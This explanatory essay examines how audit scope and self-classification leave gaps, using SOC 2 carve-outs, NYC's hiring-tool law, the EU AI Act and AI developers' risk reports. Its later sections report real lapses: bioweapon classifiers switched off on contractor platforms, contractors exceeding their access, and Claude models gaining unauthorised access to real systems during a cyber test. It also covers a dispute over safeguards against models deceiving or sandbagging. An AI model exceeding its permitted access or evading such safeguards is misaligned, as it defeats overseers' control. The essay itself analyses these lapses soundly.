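Under the carve-out method, nobody tests the host's controls for this report, but the software company's management still has to cover the host in its description of the system. According to Schneider Downs, a US accounting firm, the description has to include the services the host performs, the types of control management expects the host to have, and how management monitors the host, for example by reading the host's own SOC report every year.

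The auditor then tests the software company's controls and decides whether its monitoring of the host is appropriate. The host signs nothing and may not know that the examination is taking place. The lender has to find out for itself whether the host has the controls that the software company expects. This means obtaining the host's report, checking that the report covers the right service and months, and looking up the test results for each expected control.

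Under the inclusive method, the software company's description covers the host's services and controls as well as its own. The auditor assesses how the host has designed its controls and whether they work, and includes the results in the same report. The host's managers have to sign an assertion, in which they take formal responsibility for what the report states about their part of the system, and a representation letter, which confirms to the auditor that the information they gave is complete and correct.

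The lender has much less to check, although the host may have suppliers of its own. The lender can also quickly see which method the software company used. According to Schneider Downs, an inclusive report has the supplier's assertion in section two, after the software company's own, and the tests of the supplier's controls in section four. A company with several suppliers may include some and carve out others, so finding one supplier's signed assertion does not show that the others were included.

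A carve-out is therefore an exclusion that the company discloses. It does not meet the definition of scope gaming if readers understand what the company has left out, but many may not. Archibald and Ditto (2023) write in *Subservice Organization Management* that many organisations file a supplier's SOC 2 report without looking at it, because they assume that a supplier with a report must be in order. They give no figures, and their article is practical advice rather than research. If they are right, the carve-out method leaves a lot of checking to customers who often do not do it.

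### Controls that the report assumes

The controls that the software company expects of its host are called complementary subservice organisation controls, and those it expects of its customers are called complementary user entity controls. The software company might assume, for instance, that the lender closes an employee's chatbot account when the employee leaves. If the lender forgets, the former employee can still read customers' conversations, even if every control at the software company works.

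Both lists make the auditor's conclusion conditional. The conversations are secure if the controls at the software company, the host and the lender all work, but the auditor has tested only the software company's. A reader who sees a clean opinion and skips the lists will miss these conditions.

The more controls a report assumes, the less likely it is that all of them are in place. Suppose a report relies on ten assumed controls, each with a 95% chance of being in place. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten are in place is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In practice failures tend to cluster, because a badly run supplier will probably neglect several controls at once. This raises the chance that all ten are in place, but makes failures worse when they happen.

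The lists are still useful because they show the lender exactly what to ask about, which an ordinary clean opinion does not. But an assumed control is only a statement of what somebody else ought to do, and that person may never have read it.

### Why companies carve suppliers out

Most carve-outs have ordinary explanations. A large cloud host may have many thousands of business customers. If each customer wanted the host included in its own examination, the host would have to admit thousands of auditors to test the same controls. Buying one examination and giving every customer the report is far cheaper for the host. Schneider Downs says a carve-out may be appropriate when, for example, a suitable SOC report exists or the company has its own controls for governing the supplier.

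The inclusive method also requires the supplier's cooperation, and a small software company has little power over a large host. The host's managers may not want to sign an assertion in a report they do not control. Schneider Downs advises management to choose the method before the reporting period begins and to consider the risk that the supplier will refuse to take part.

If the software company withholds evidence, that is a scope limitation and can prevent it from receiving a clean opinion. But the company can still receive one when the host declines in advance to take part, because it can carve the host out. Schneider Downs lists a supplier's unwillingness to commit as one of the situations that suit a carve-out.

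The firm recommends considering the inclusive method when the supplier has no report of its own, or when it does so much of the work that leaving it out would make the report less useful. This is sensible, but it can't be done when a supplier has no report and also refuses to be examined, which is when readers need it most. Management will then carve the supplier out, and nobody will test its controls, yet it will get the same label as a supplier with an excellent report.

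Small suppliers often lack a report because they cannot afford one. Archibald and Ditto do not think a customer should drop them for this. They suggest that the customer and supplier agree on a minimum list of controls, and that a network assessment and a scan for known weaknesses can partly replace a report. These substitutes are reasonable for a firm that hosts software, but they would reveal nothing about whom the firm hires. Archibald and Ditto recommend that suppliers run background checks and check references when hiring, but think a customer can usually accept a one-paragraph explanation of the supplier's practices. Such an explanation is easy to get but proves very little about how the supplier hires.

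The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body behind SOC reports, treats suppliers differently in its cybersecurity examination. The examination covers an organisation's programme for managing cybersecurity risk, rather than a service it sells. Management is responsible for all controls within the programme, including those a supplier operates. The software company could not exclude the host's controls, and a serious failure at the host would count against the company's own programme.

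The cybersecurity examination requires management to find out whether a control at the host is missing before signing, whereas a carve-out leaves the reader to notice that nobody tested the control. Making management responsible does not by itself produce evidence. The software company might still know nothing about the host except what it reads in the host's SOC report, and its auditor might have little more.

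### Four clean reports and an untested control

The longer the chain of suppliers, the easier it is for a control to be missed by all of them. Suppose the lender's chatbot now depends on four companies. The software company sells the chatbot, a model provider supplies the language model inside it, and a cloud host runs the computers for both. The model provider also sends a sample of real conversations to a data-labelling firm, whose workers rate the answers so that the provider can improve the model.

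The conversations contain people's debts, incomes and addresses, so somebody has to screen the labellers, at least by confirming their identities and checking for fraud convictions. In this invented example, all four companies hold clean SOC 2 reports.

| Company | What its report covers | Whom it relies on to screen the labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | The chatbot application | The model provider |
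| Model provider | The model and the interface that customers use | The labelling firm |
| Cloud host | The data centres and the host's own staff | Its customers, who decide whom to let in |
| Labelling firm | The software on which labellers work | The model provider, as the customer who sets the requirements |

The model provider states in writing that it expects the labelling firm to screen its workers. The labelling firm states that it expects customers to specify any screening they want and to check that it happened. Each has assigned the control to the other, and neither auditor has tested it. The cloud host screens only its own engineers. All four opinions can be correct, and nobody has lied.

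The lender could discover this by reading all three reports. It would find the assumption about the model provider in the first report and ask for the provider's report. There it would find the assumption about the labelling firm and ask for that firm's report. It would know something was wrong only when it saw that the third report refers back to the model provider. But the lender has a contract only with the software company. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence with their own customers, so the labelling firm has no particular reason to answer the lender's request.

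If the model provider had used the inclusive method for the labelling firm, its auditor would have had to test the firm's screening and would have found none. The software company's choice of method matters less, because even if it included the model provider in its own report, management would have to decide separately whether to include the labelling firm, which is one step further away.

The model provider's report might also omit the labelling firm entirely. Archibald and Ditto point out that only some vendors are subservice organisations. The term applies to suppliers whose controls the company needs in order to meet the criteria. A model provider could argue that labellers help to train the next model and have no part in running the present one, which would make their employer an ordinary vendor. The lender would then have no assumed control to follow up. An unclassified supplier can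 therefore be more dangerous to a reader than one the company has openly carved out.

Nobody in the example has tried to deceive the lender, but a company could exploit the same structure deliberately. Shortly before the examination, it could move a process it knows is weak to a supplier and then carve the supplier out. As with other exclusions, a reader could not tell the motive from the documents alone.

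### Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the developer's own assessment of its Claude models, describes a real case that resembles the last link of this chain. The company had published a favourable rating, later found that it had overlooked a group of outsiders with access to its models, and changed the rating. The report is not an assurance engagement, and no outside assessor had given a conclusion on the relevant part.

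Developers use human feedback to improve their models. Anthropic's *model training notice* describes a procedure in which the model gives several responses to the same prompt and human reviewers judge them for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Outside firms employ many of these reviewers, who work on platforms separate from the products the public uses.

Anthropic also runs blocking classifiers, programs that monitor a model's traffic and are meant to stop it from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers covered none of the traffic on the human-feedback platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most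 of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

According to Anthropic, someone had configured these platforms with a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off the blocking. The setting also stopped the company from recording the warnings that would have gone to its reviewers, and those warnings would normally have revealed the failure.

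The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the 50,000 people. Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that its policy is concerned with, and that before April 2026 a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one of them. The invented chain lacked only one control, but here the screening was lax and the classifiers were missing at the same time. Ordinarily, each of these controls would have made a weakness in the other less worrying.

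The classifiers were Anthropic's own control, so this was not a carve-out in the accountants' sense. An auditor who visited the vendors would have found the poor screening but might have learned nothing about the classifiers, and testing the classifiers on the public products would have shown them working. To discover the problem, someone had to ask whether the classifiers covered the vendors' workers.

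### What the review of the transcripts found

After the discovery, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed on the platforms during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately ask for dangerous material to test whether a model refuses.

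According to The Next Web, staff then read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly worrying misuse, although a handful of conversations dealt with subjects that have both harmless and harmful applications. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary from rud.is, summarises the argument that a model would have to help someone repeatedly over several weeks to make a meaningful difference to a weapons programme.

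This is reassuring, but the staff read only conversations that the model had flagged, so they would have missed any dangerous one it failed to flag. The sample of red-teaming transcripts was also small, at 30 out of 378. If 34 of the 378 had contained real misuse, a random sample of that size would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. These transcripts are also hard to judge, because people paid to ask dangerous questions write much the same things as people who want the answers.

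Short conversations also do not rule out sustained use, because one person can hold many of them on the same subject. The 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. Most of them were presumably rating answers about topics such as cooking and spreadsheets, and the average does not show what any one person did.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, objects to the underlying assumption. On this view, someone attempting to make a weapon may be stuck on only one or a few problems, so that even a single conversation could help substantially. Anthropic and its critic disagree here about how such projects fail, and the transcripts cannot settle that. They can only show whether anyone appears to have tried. On the evidence that Anthropic has published, probably nobody did, and "probably" is about as far as the evidence goes.

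Because of this episode, Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. thezvi considers this the right thing to worry about. This gap may well have caused no harm, but Anthropic missed it for eleven months, which suggests that its searches can overlook gaps of this size.

### How the February report missed it

The gap existed when Anthropic published its previous report, the February *Risk Report* (2026). The company presented it as an assessment of its "activities as a whole" and said it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible".

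Anthropic listed real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users it had exempted from them among the protections behind that rating. The workers on the human-feedback platforms were exempt in practice, but Anthropic had not vetted them. Both statements may have been accurate for the products and users the staff had in mind, but a reader would reasonably have taken them to apply to everyone with access to the more capable models.

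By August, the company acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and restated the February rating as low instead of very low. In the same document, Anthropic separately raised its current rating for misaligned behaviour by its models from very low to low. That change followed incidents in cybersecurity tests and was unrelated to the labellers.

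The risk rating describes how much danger there was at the time, not how much harm followed, which is why it could rise even though no clear misuse was found. More people had unprotected access than Anthropic had thought, so the danger was greater than it had estimated. thezvi complains that the boundary between "very low" and "low" has no strict definition, so a reader cannot translate the correction into a probability.

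The way Anthropic had organised its risk reporting may partly explain the omission. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online post about a different dispute, quotes the scope clause of the company's policy as it stood earlier in 2026. The clause required a Risk Report to cover all publicly deployed models and internal models that might pose significant additional risks. The February report followed a similar plan and discussed which models were relevant to each danger.

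A list of models can be complete and still not show this kind of gap. The company knew about the models the labellers were using and had tested them, but its staff overlooked a route by which people reached those models without the usual protection. A contractor's platform is also hard to classify as either public or internal deployment, because the people using it are neither members of the public nor employees. The lender would face the same difficulty if its inventory of AI systems did not record who could use each one and through which company.

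Outside review did not close the gap either. METR (2026) reviewed only the February report's section on automating research and development. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, to request external reviews of Risk Reports, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). thezvi notes that the Trust did not request one for August. A reviewer working only from the February text would have been unlikely to find the problem anyway, because no part of the rating openly depended on the labellers.

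A SOC-style list of assumed controls might have helped. If Anthropic had been required to list what it expected its labelling vendors to do, it would have had to include a sentence such as "we rely on vendors to screen reviewers who can use our models", and someone might have asked what would happen if the vendors did not. But people rarely list assumptions they do not know they are making, so the list might still have left out the staff's belief that the classifiers were on.

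### Oversight or gaming

Everything Anthropic has disclosed suggests that the gap was an oversight. A company that had set its scope to get a good rating would have had little reason to report the gap six months later, lower its assessment of its earlier safety and warn that there might be others. thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing much that it did not have to. Anthropic said it published such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same ones.

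Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check who applied the setting or whether anyone raised the matter before April 2026. But the alternative explanation would require that somebody knew about the gap and kept quiet, and no public evidence suggests that.

The Next Web observed in August that no rival of Anthropic had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers may have had no such gaps, may not have looked, or may have found some and said nothing. The disclosed failures therefore don't show that Anthropic is unusually careless with its suppliers, because counting them would make the most open company look the worst.

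### Other suppliers with access to the models

The labelling vendors were involved in a second incident. In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic that a few of the vendors' contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors did not obtain the model's weights or any customer data. This incident was much smaller in scale than the other gap, but the contractors deliberately exceeded their permitted access, so the case for screening labellers is supported by a real example as well as an invented one.

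Companies that test models are also suppliers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were intentionally run without their usual safeguards during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the internet because a third party's test environment was set up incorrectly.

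Switching off a model's safeguards for a test is reasonable if the test environment is sealed. The seal was in effect a complementary control, which the developer relied on and the supplier was supposed to operate. thezvi reports that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. An outside tester normally provides assurance about a developer, but here the tester's own environment needed assuring too, and a report on the model alone would not have covered it.

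Cloud hosting raises a less obvious version of the problem, because developers often keep their models on other companies' computers, where the host's engineers may have unusual opportunities to steal them. Anthropic's main security standard previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and any insiders whom a state had compromised. The scope of this exclusion depends partly on whether "insiders" means only Anthropic's staff or also engineers at the companies that host its models.

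Anthropic published that exclusion, so a customer worried about theft can ask which meaning applies and request the host's own report on how it controls its engineers. Nobody outside the company could have asked the equivalent question about the human-feedback platforms in February 2026, because Anthropic had not yet realised there was anything to exclude.

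## Letting the organisation decide whether a rule applies

A company that uses a carve-out in a SOC report has to describe the supplier whose controls nobody tested, but a company that decides it needs no audit leaves no such record. Suppose the lender's city passes a law requiring an annual audit of any AI system that "makes" lending decisions. The lender's lawyers point out that a loan officer signs every rejection, so the model only gives advice. The lender accepts this, commissions no audit and publishes nothing.

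This can happen when an organisation must be audited only if it meets a definition or threshold, it judges for itself whether it does, and nobody else sees when it decides that it doesn't. In the lender's case, the threshold determines whether there is an audit at all, unlike materiality, the threshold that financial auditors apply during an audit that takes place anyway.

This does not quite fit the definition of scope gaming, because there is no favourable conclusion for anyone to misread. But the lack of a published audit can still mislead people. A loan applicant who has heard of the law may take it to mean that the lender doesn't use AI to make its decisions.

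### New York City's definition of a hiring tool

The best-documented case is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers may use an automated employment decision tool, such as a program that scores CVs, only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

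The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), gives three tests for whether the law covers a tool. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI; it must help with hiring or promotion decisions, including early screening; and it must "substantially assist" or replace human discretion.

Most arguments concern the last test. Under the Department's rules, a tool meets it if the employer relies only on the tool's score or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, for example by a recruiter.

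Suppose two employers rent the same CV-scoring program from the same vendor. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and experience 30% each. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other criterion. The second gives interviews 40%, and the score and experience 30% each, so the law does not apply, even though the program is identical and may have the same bias. The law would also not apply to an employer that weighted all three equally.

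These weights may have little to do with how much the program matters in practice. If 500 people apply for a job and recruiters read only the 30 applications with the highest scores, the program has eliminated 94% of the applicants before the first interview. For *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black interviewed lawyers and auditors two months after enforcement began. One of the lawyers, K.C. Halm, said that such an employer is arguably relying on the tool alone, which would bring it back within the law. Halm added that it is unclear how many applications a tool may discard before that happens.

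Whether the program needs an audit also depends on when the employer uses it. The law protects people who have applied for a specific position, so the Department does not apply it to tools that search a bank of CVs or pick people to invite to apply. An employer can therefore use the program without an audit to choose whom to approach, but may need an audit to use the same program on the applications it receives.

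The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for the audit. This is partly because the city can regulate employers in New York more easily than software companies elsewhere. The arrangement also makes some sense because only the employer knows how much weight it gives the score. For the same reason, an outsider cannot check the employer's answer by looking at the software.

### What a search of 391 employers found

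In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. The employers were a random sample from a list mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates and leading internship providers. After an hour's training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

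The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law, because the organisation decides whether the law applies to it. The researchers call this null compliance, and they reject the conclusion that about 5% of employers complied. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, which the table compares with the law's requirements.

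| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool meets the definition |
| It uses a tool and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if that judgement is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for or waiting on an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
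| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk | Yes |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, though it still has to put the audit summary online |
| It has published the documents where hardly anyone will find them | Possibly, because it has to post the summary conspicuously |

The list includes honest behaviour, accidental omission and deliberate evasion, which all look the same on an employer's website. The search result is therefore consistent with very different rates of compliance. Fleischer-Black cites studies in which about 75% of large companies used tools of this kind. If 75% of the 267 employers did, and every tool met the legal definition, about 200 of them should have published an audit and only 7% of those did. If the 14 that published were the only ones with a covered tool, compliance was 100%.

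Even a published audit doesn't reliably show that the rule covers an employer, because some companies publish out of caution. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool did not meet the definition.

The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Two of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers supplied an audit that the students had not found. Employers who hire Cornell graduates are also not typical of the city. These limits are far too small to explain the gap between 7% and 100%, which comes from not knowing how many employers the law covers.

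### Why employers published nothing

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer could give that answer because it used no tool or because it thought its tool fell outside the definition. Fleischer-Black's interviews suggest that the second reason was common among companies that had taken advice. In April 2023 the Department issued its final rules, which made it clearer that a tool's output has to outweigh the other factors. Paul White, who audits employers' workforce practices, reported that several clients then put their audits aside because they believed people were sufficiently involved in their decisions.

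Some employers discussed not using their tools for New York jobs. One respondent in the Cornell study had done this while continuing to use such tools elsewhere. This complies with the law and arguably gives New Yorkers what it intended, but applicants in other cities still face a tool that may never have been audited.

Other arguments were weaker. Some companies may have reasoned that "publish" meant giving the audit summary to candidates but not to the public, although the Department's guidance is to put it on their website or link to it. The Cornell students also found statements telling applicants that an employer did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt the employer, because the law also covers a tool whose output is given more weight than any other criterion.

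Employers have a financial reason to find such arguments convincing. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool that performs badly in its audit. But the audit has to include impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 may justify an investigation. An employer that publishes such an audit gives anyone who wants to sue evidence to use against it.

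According to *Null Compliance*, the maximum fine for ignoring the law is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that sees a one in fifty chance of being fined would expect a year of ignoring the law to cost at most about $11,000 in fines.

The published results fit this explanation. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

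The researchers do not treat this as proof, and sample size could account for some of the pattern. The insurer The Hartford audited two jobs with about 140 applications each and reported ratios as low as 0.33, which its auditor warned might be "volatile or meaningless". Morgan Stanley audited more than 263,000 applications and reported no ratio below 0.9. Large pools give steadier ratios, but that alone would not push nearly all of them above 0.8 if most tools really do fall short. Some employers are probably withholding bad results, though nobody can say how many.

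### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

The city was supposed to catch any employers that wrongly excluded themselves. The New York State Comptroller audited the Department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025 as Audit Report 2024-N-6.

The Department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

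The comparison is damaging for the Department, but it reveals little about null compliance. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the Department had missed faults in documents it could read, at companies that had at least acted as if the law applied to them. The sample included no companies that had published nothing, so the comparison cannot show how many of those companies should have published an audit. The Comptroller also described the 17 faults only as potential violations, and they may involve fewer than 17 companies because one company can have several.

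Other findings are more relevant to the silent employers. The Department admitted that its technical knowledge was limited, and the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to help. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the Department did not consistently use this help when deciding whether a tool met the definition and so fell under the law.

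The city relied mainly on complaints, and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached the Department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A better telephone line would solve only part of the problem, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

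The Department accepted most of the 13 recommendations, but declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and argued there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a poor argument because the law lets employers exclude themselves without saying so, and the Department would see much the same thing whether hardly any employers were breaking the law or hundreds were.

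The city may since have become more willing to investigate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who is interested in algorithmic decision-making and has the authority to issue subpoenas. *Null Compliance* described the law as giving the Department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the Department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the Department could ask a sample of silent employers which tools they use and how they reached their conclusion.

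The city has a similar problem with its own agencies. City & State (2026) reported on a separate state audit, which noted that the city relies on agencies to declare the AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. Agencies could have become more diligent about reporting, or they could have been using more AI.

### Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act

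The EU also lets companies exclude themselves, but it requires them to record the decision. The AI Act lists uses of AI that normally count as high-risk, including screening job applicants and assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and have it assessed against the Act's requirements before selling it.

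Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their finances or behaviour, can never qualify for this exemption.

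The lender's loan model evaluates each applicant's finances, so it would almost certainly count as profiling and remain high-risk. A program that sorts incoming documents into payslips and bank statements could reasonably be called a narrow procedural task. A program that summarises each application for a loan officer is harder to classify. Its provider could call this preparatory work, but a summary that leaves out ten years of punctual repayments may lead the officer to reject the applicant.

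A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, keeps the requirement on the ground that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

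However, the amendments removed two items from the registration form. Providers no longer have to list the countries where the system is available or give a short summary of why they consider it not high-risk. They still have to name the condition they rely on. The database will therefore show that a provider regards its CV program as preparatory work, but the reasons will be in a document that only the authorities can demand. Dropping the summary saves providers very little effort, since they have to write the full assessment anyway, and it removes the part that outsiders would most want to check.

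The amendments also give providers some influence over another category, AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Whether such a system has a safety function now depends on its intended purpose "as determined by the provider". For example, a program that monitors a lift's motor could have a safety function if the provider sells it to prevent accidents, but not if the provider sells it only to save electricity.

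Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an authority that disagrees with a provider's classification can require the provider to make the system comply with the rules. The provider also faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules, but the authority may find it hard to prove intent from a document that the provider wrote to justify its classification.

Nobody yet knows how well this will work. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, and postponed the rules for listed uses until 2 December 2027. Most systems on the market by then will stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, and the provider will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant.

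### Thresholds for the most capable models

For general-purpose models, legislators have tended to use numbers instead of descriptions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with large revenues. According to Fortune (2026), companies with revenues above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which brings additional duties. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the EU's presumption but would not be a frontier model in California.

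These numbers leave less room for argument than "substantially assist", but the developer still does the counting. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it afterwards. California's definition includes the refinement, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model counts as a frontier model. If the company counted only the initial training, it would put itself below the threshold, and outsiders without its records could only estimate the total.

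Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, giving it some of the larger model's abilities using a fraction of the computation.

The EU deals with part of this problem by requiring a developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold to notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. The Commission therefore sees every formal request for an exception, but it doesn't hear from a company that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its model is below the threshold.

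Revenue is easier to verify, because companies have other reasons to keep accurate accounts. California also counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by splitting into smaller companies. But revenue has even less to do with danger than computing power does. A start-up with sales of $300 million could train the same model as a rival with $600 million without having to publish a framework. The threshold exists to spare small companies the cost, which is a reasonable aim. When OpenAI called for a stricter law in August 2026, one expert told Fortune that such a law might hold back its competitors.

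A developer above every threshold can still have an incident that none of its legal duties cover. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that this happened to OpenAI in July 2026.

Before these rules applied, a developer could exempt a model from safety reporting by how it classified the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document where it normally reports a model's safety tests. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI later added that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was less capable than its existing o3 model. These are sensible reasons to do less testing but weaker reasons to publish nothing, because readers could not check the comparison without seeing the results.

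The following month, OpenAI started a web page with safety results for several of its models, including GPT-4.1. California's law now requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it defines "frontier" by computing power, not by the developer's opinion. But OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.1, so an outsider could not tell whether the law would require a report for a similar model.

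### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires additional safeguards for a model that reaches the "High" level in any of several kinds of dangerous capability. OpenAI runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached that level. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), OpenAI treated its new programming model as High for biology but not for AI self-improvement.

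Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the disputed model was the first OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI may have broken the law as well as its own promise, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

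OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, a model needs these safeguards only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it had explained the intended meaning in the system card.

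OpenAI was therefore judging both what its rule meant and whether the model met it, and either judgement alone could remove the duty. If High cyber capability is enough, the results of the autonomy tests are irrelevant. If long-range autonomy is also necessary, the duty depends on those tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The April 2025 version of the framework listed long-range autonomy among the capabilities that OpenAI was still researching and had not set a threshold for.

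OpenAI's reading has a rationale, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour has less opportunity to carry out a hidden plan, however good it is at breaking into computers. OpenAI also disclosed its interpretation before anyone had complained, but only when it released the model, so outsiders could not object beforehand. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work, which makes it harder to accept that the new one lacked autonomy.

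Courts often resolve an ambiguity in a contract against whoever drafted it. A safety framework is not a contract, but the same principle would favour the Midas Project, because OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity before the release.

Nolan asked the office of California's Attorney General, which enforces the law, about the case, but it would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Outsiders could not tell whether the state had accepted OpenAI's reading, doubted it or never considered it.

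Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law demands so little. A developer can adopt almost any safety plan, provided it follows the plan and does not mislead people about it. This gives companies an incentive to set vague thresholds, which make a breach harder to prove and let the company explain afterwards what it meant.

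### The case for self-classification

Self-classification would be hard to eliminate. An employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score, and a regulator could find out only by examining the employer's hiring process. If every company needed an official ruling before using a tool, the queue would be very long. New York's Department struggled to review 32 published audits. Applying strict rules to all software would also burden harmless programs, such as one that schedules interviews. *Null Compliance* accepts that regulators commonly leave such judgements to the companies they regulate.

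Taxpayers also decide for themselves which deductions they can claim, but they have to enter each one on a return that the tax authority can check. Local Law 144 doesn't require organisations to file a similar record when they decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

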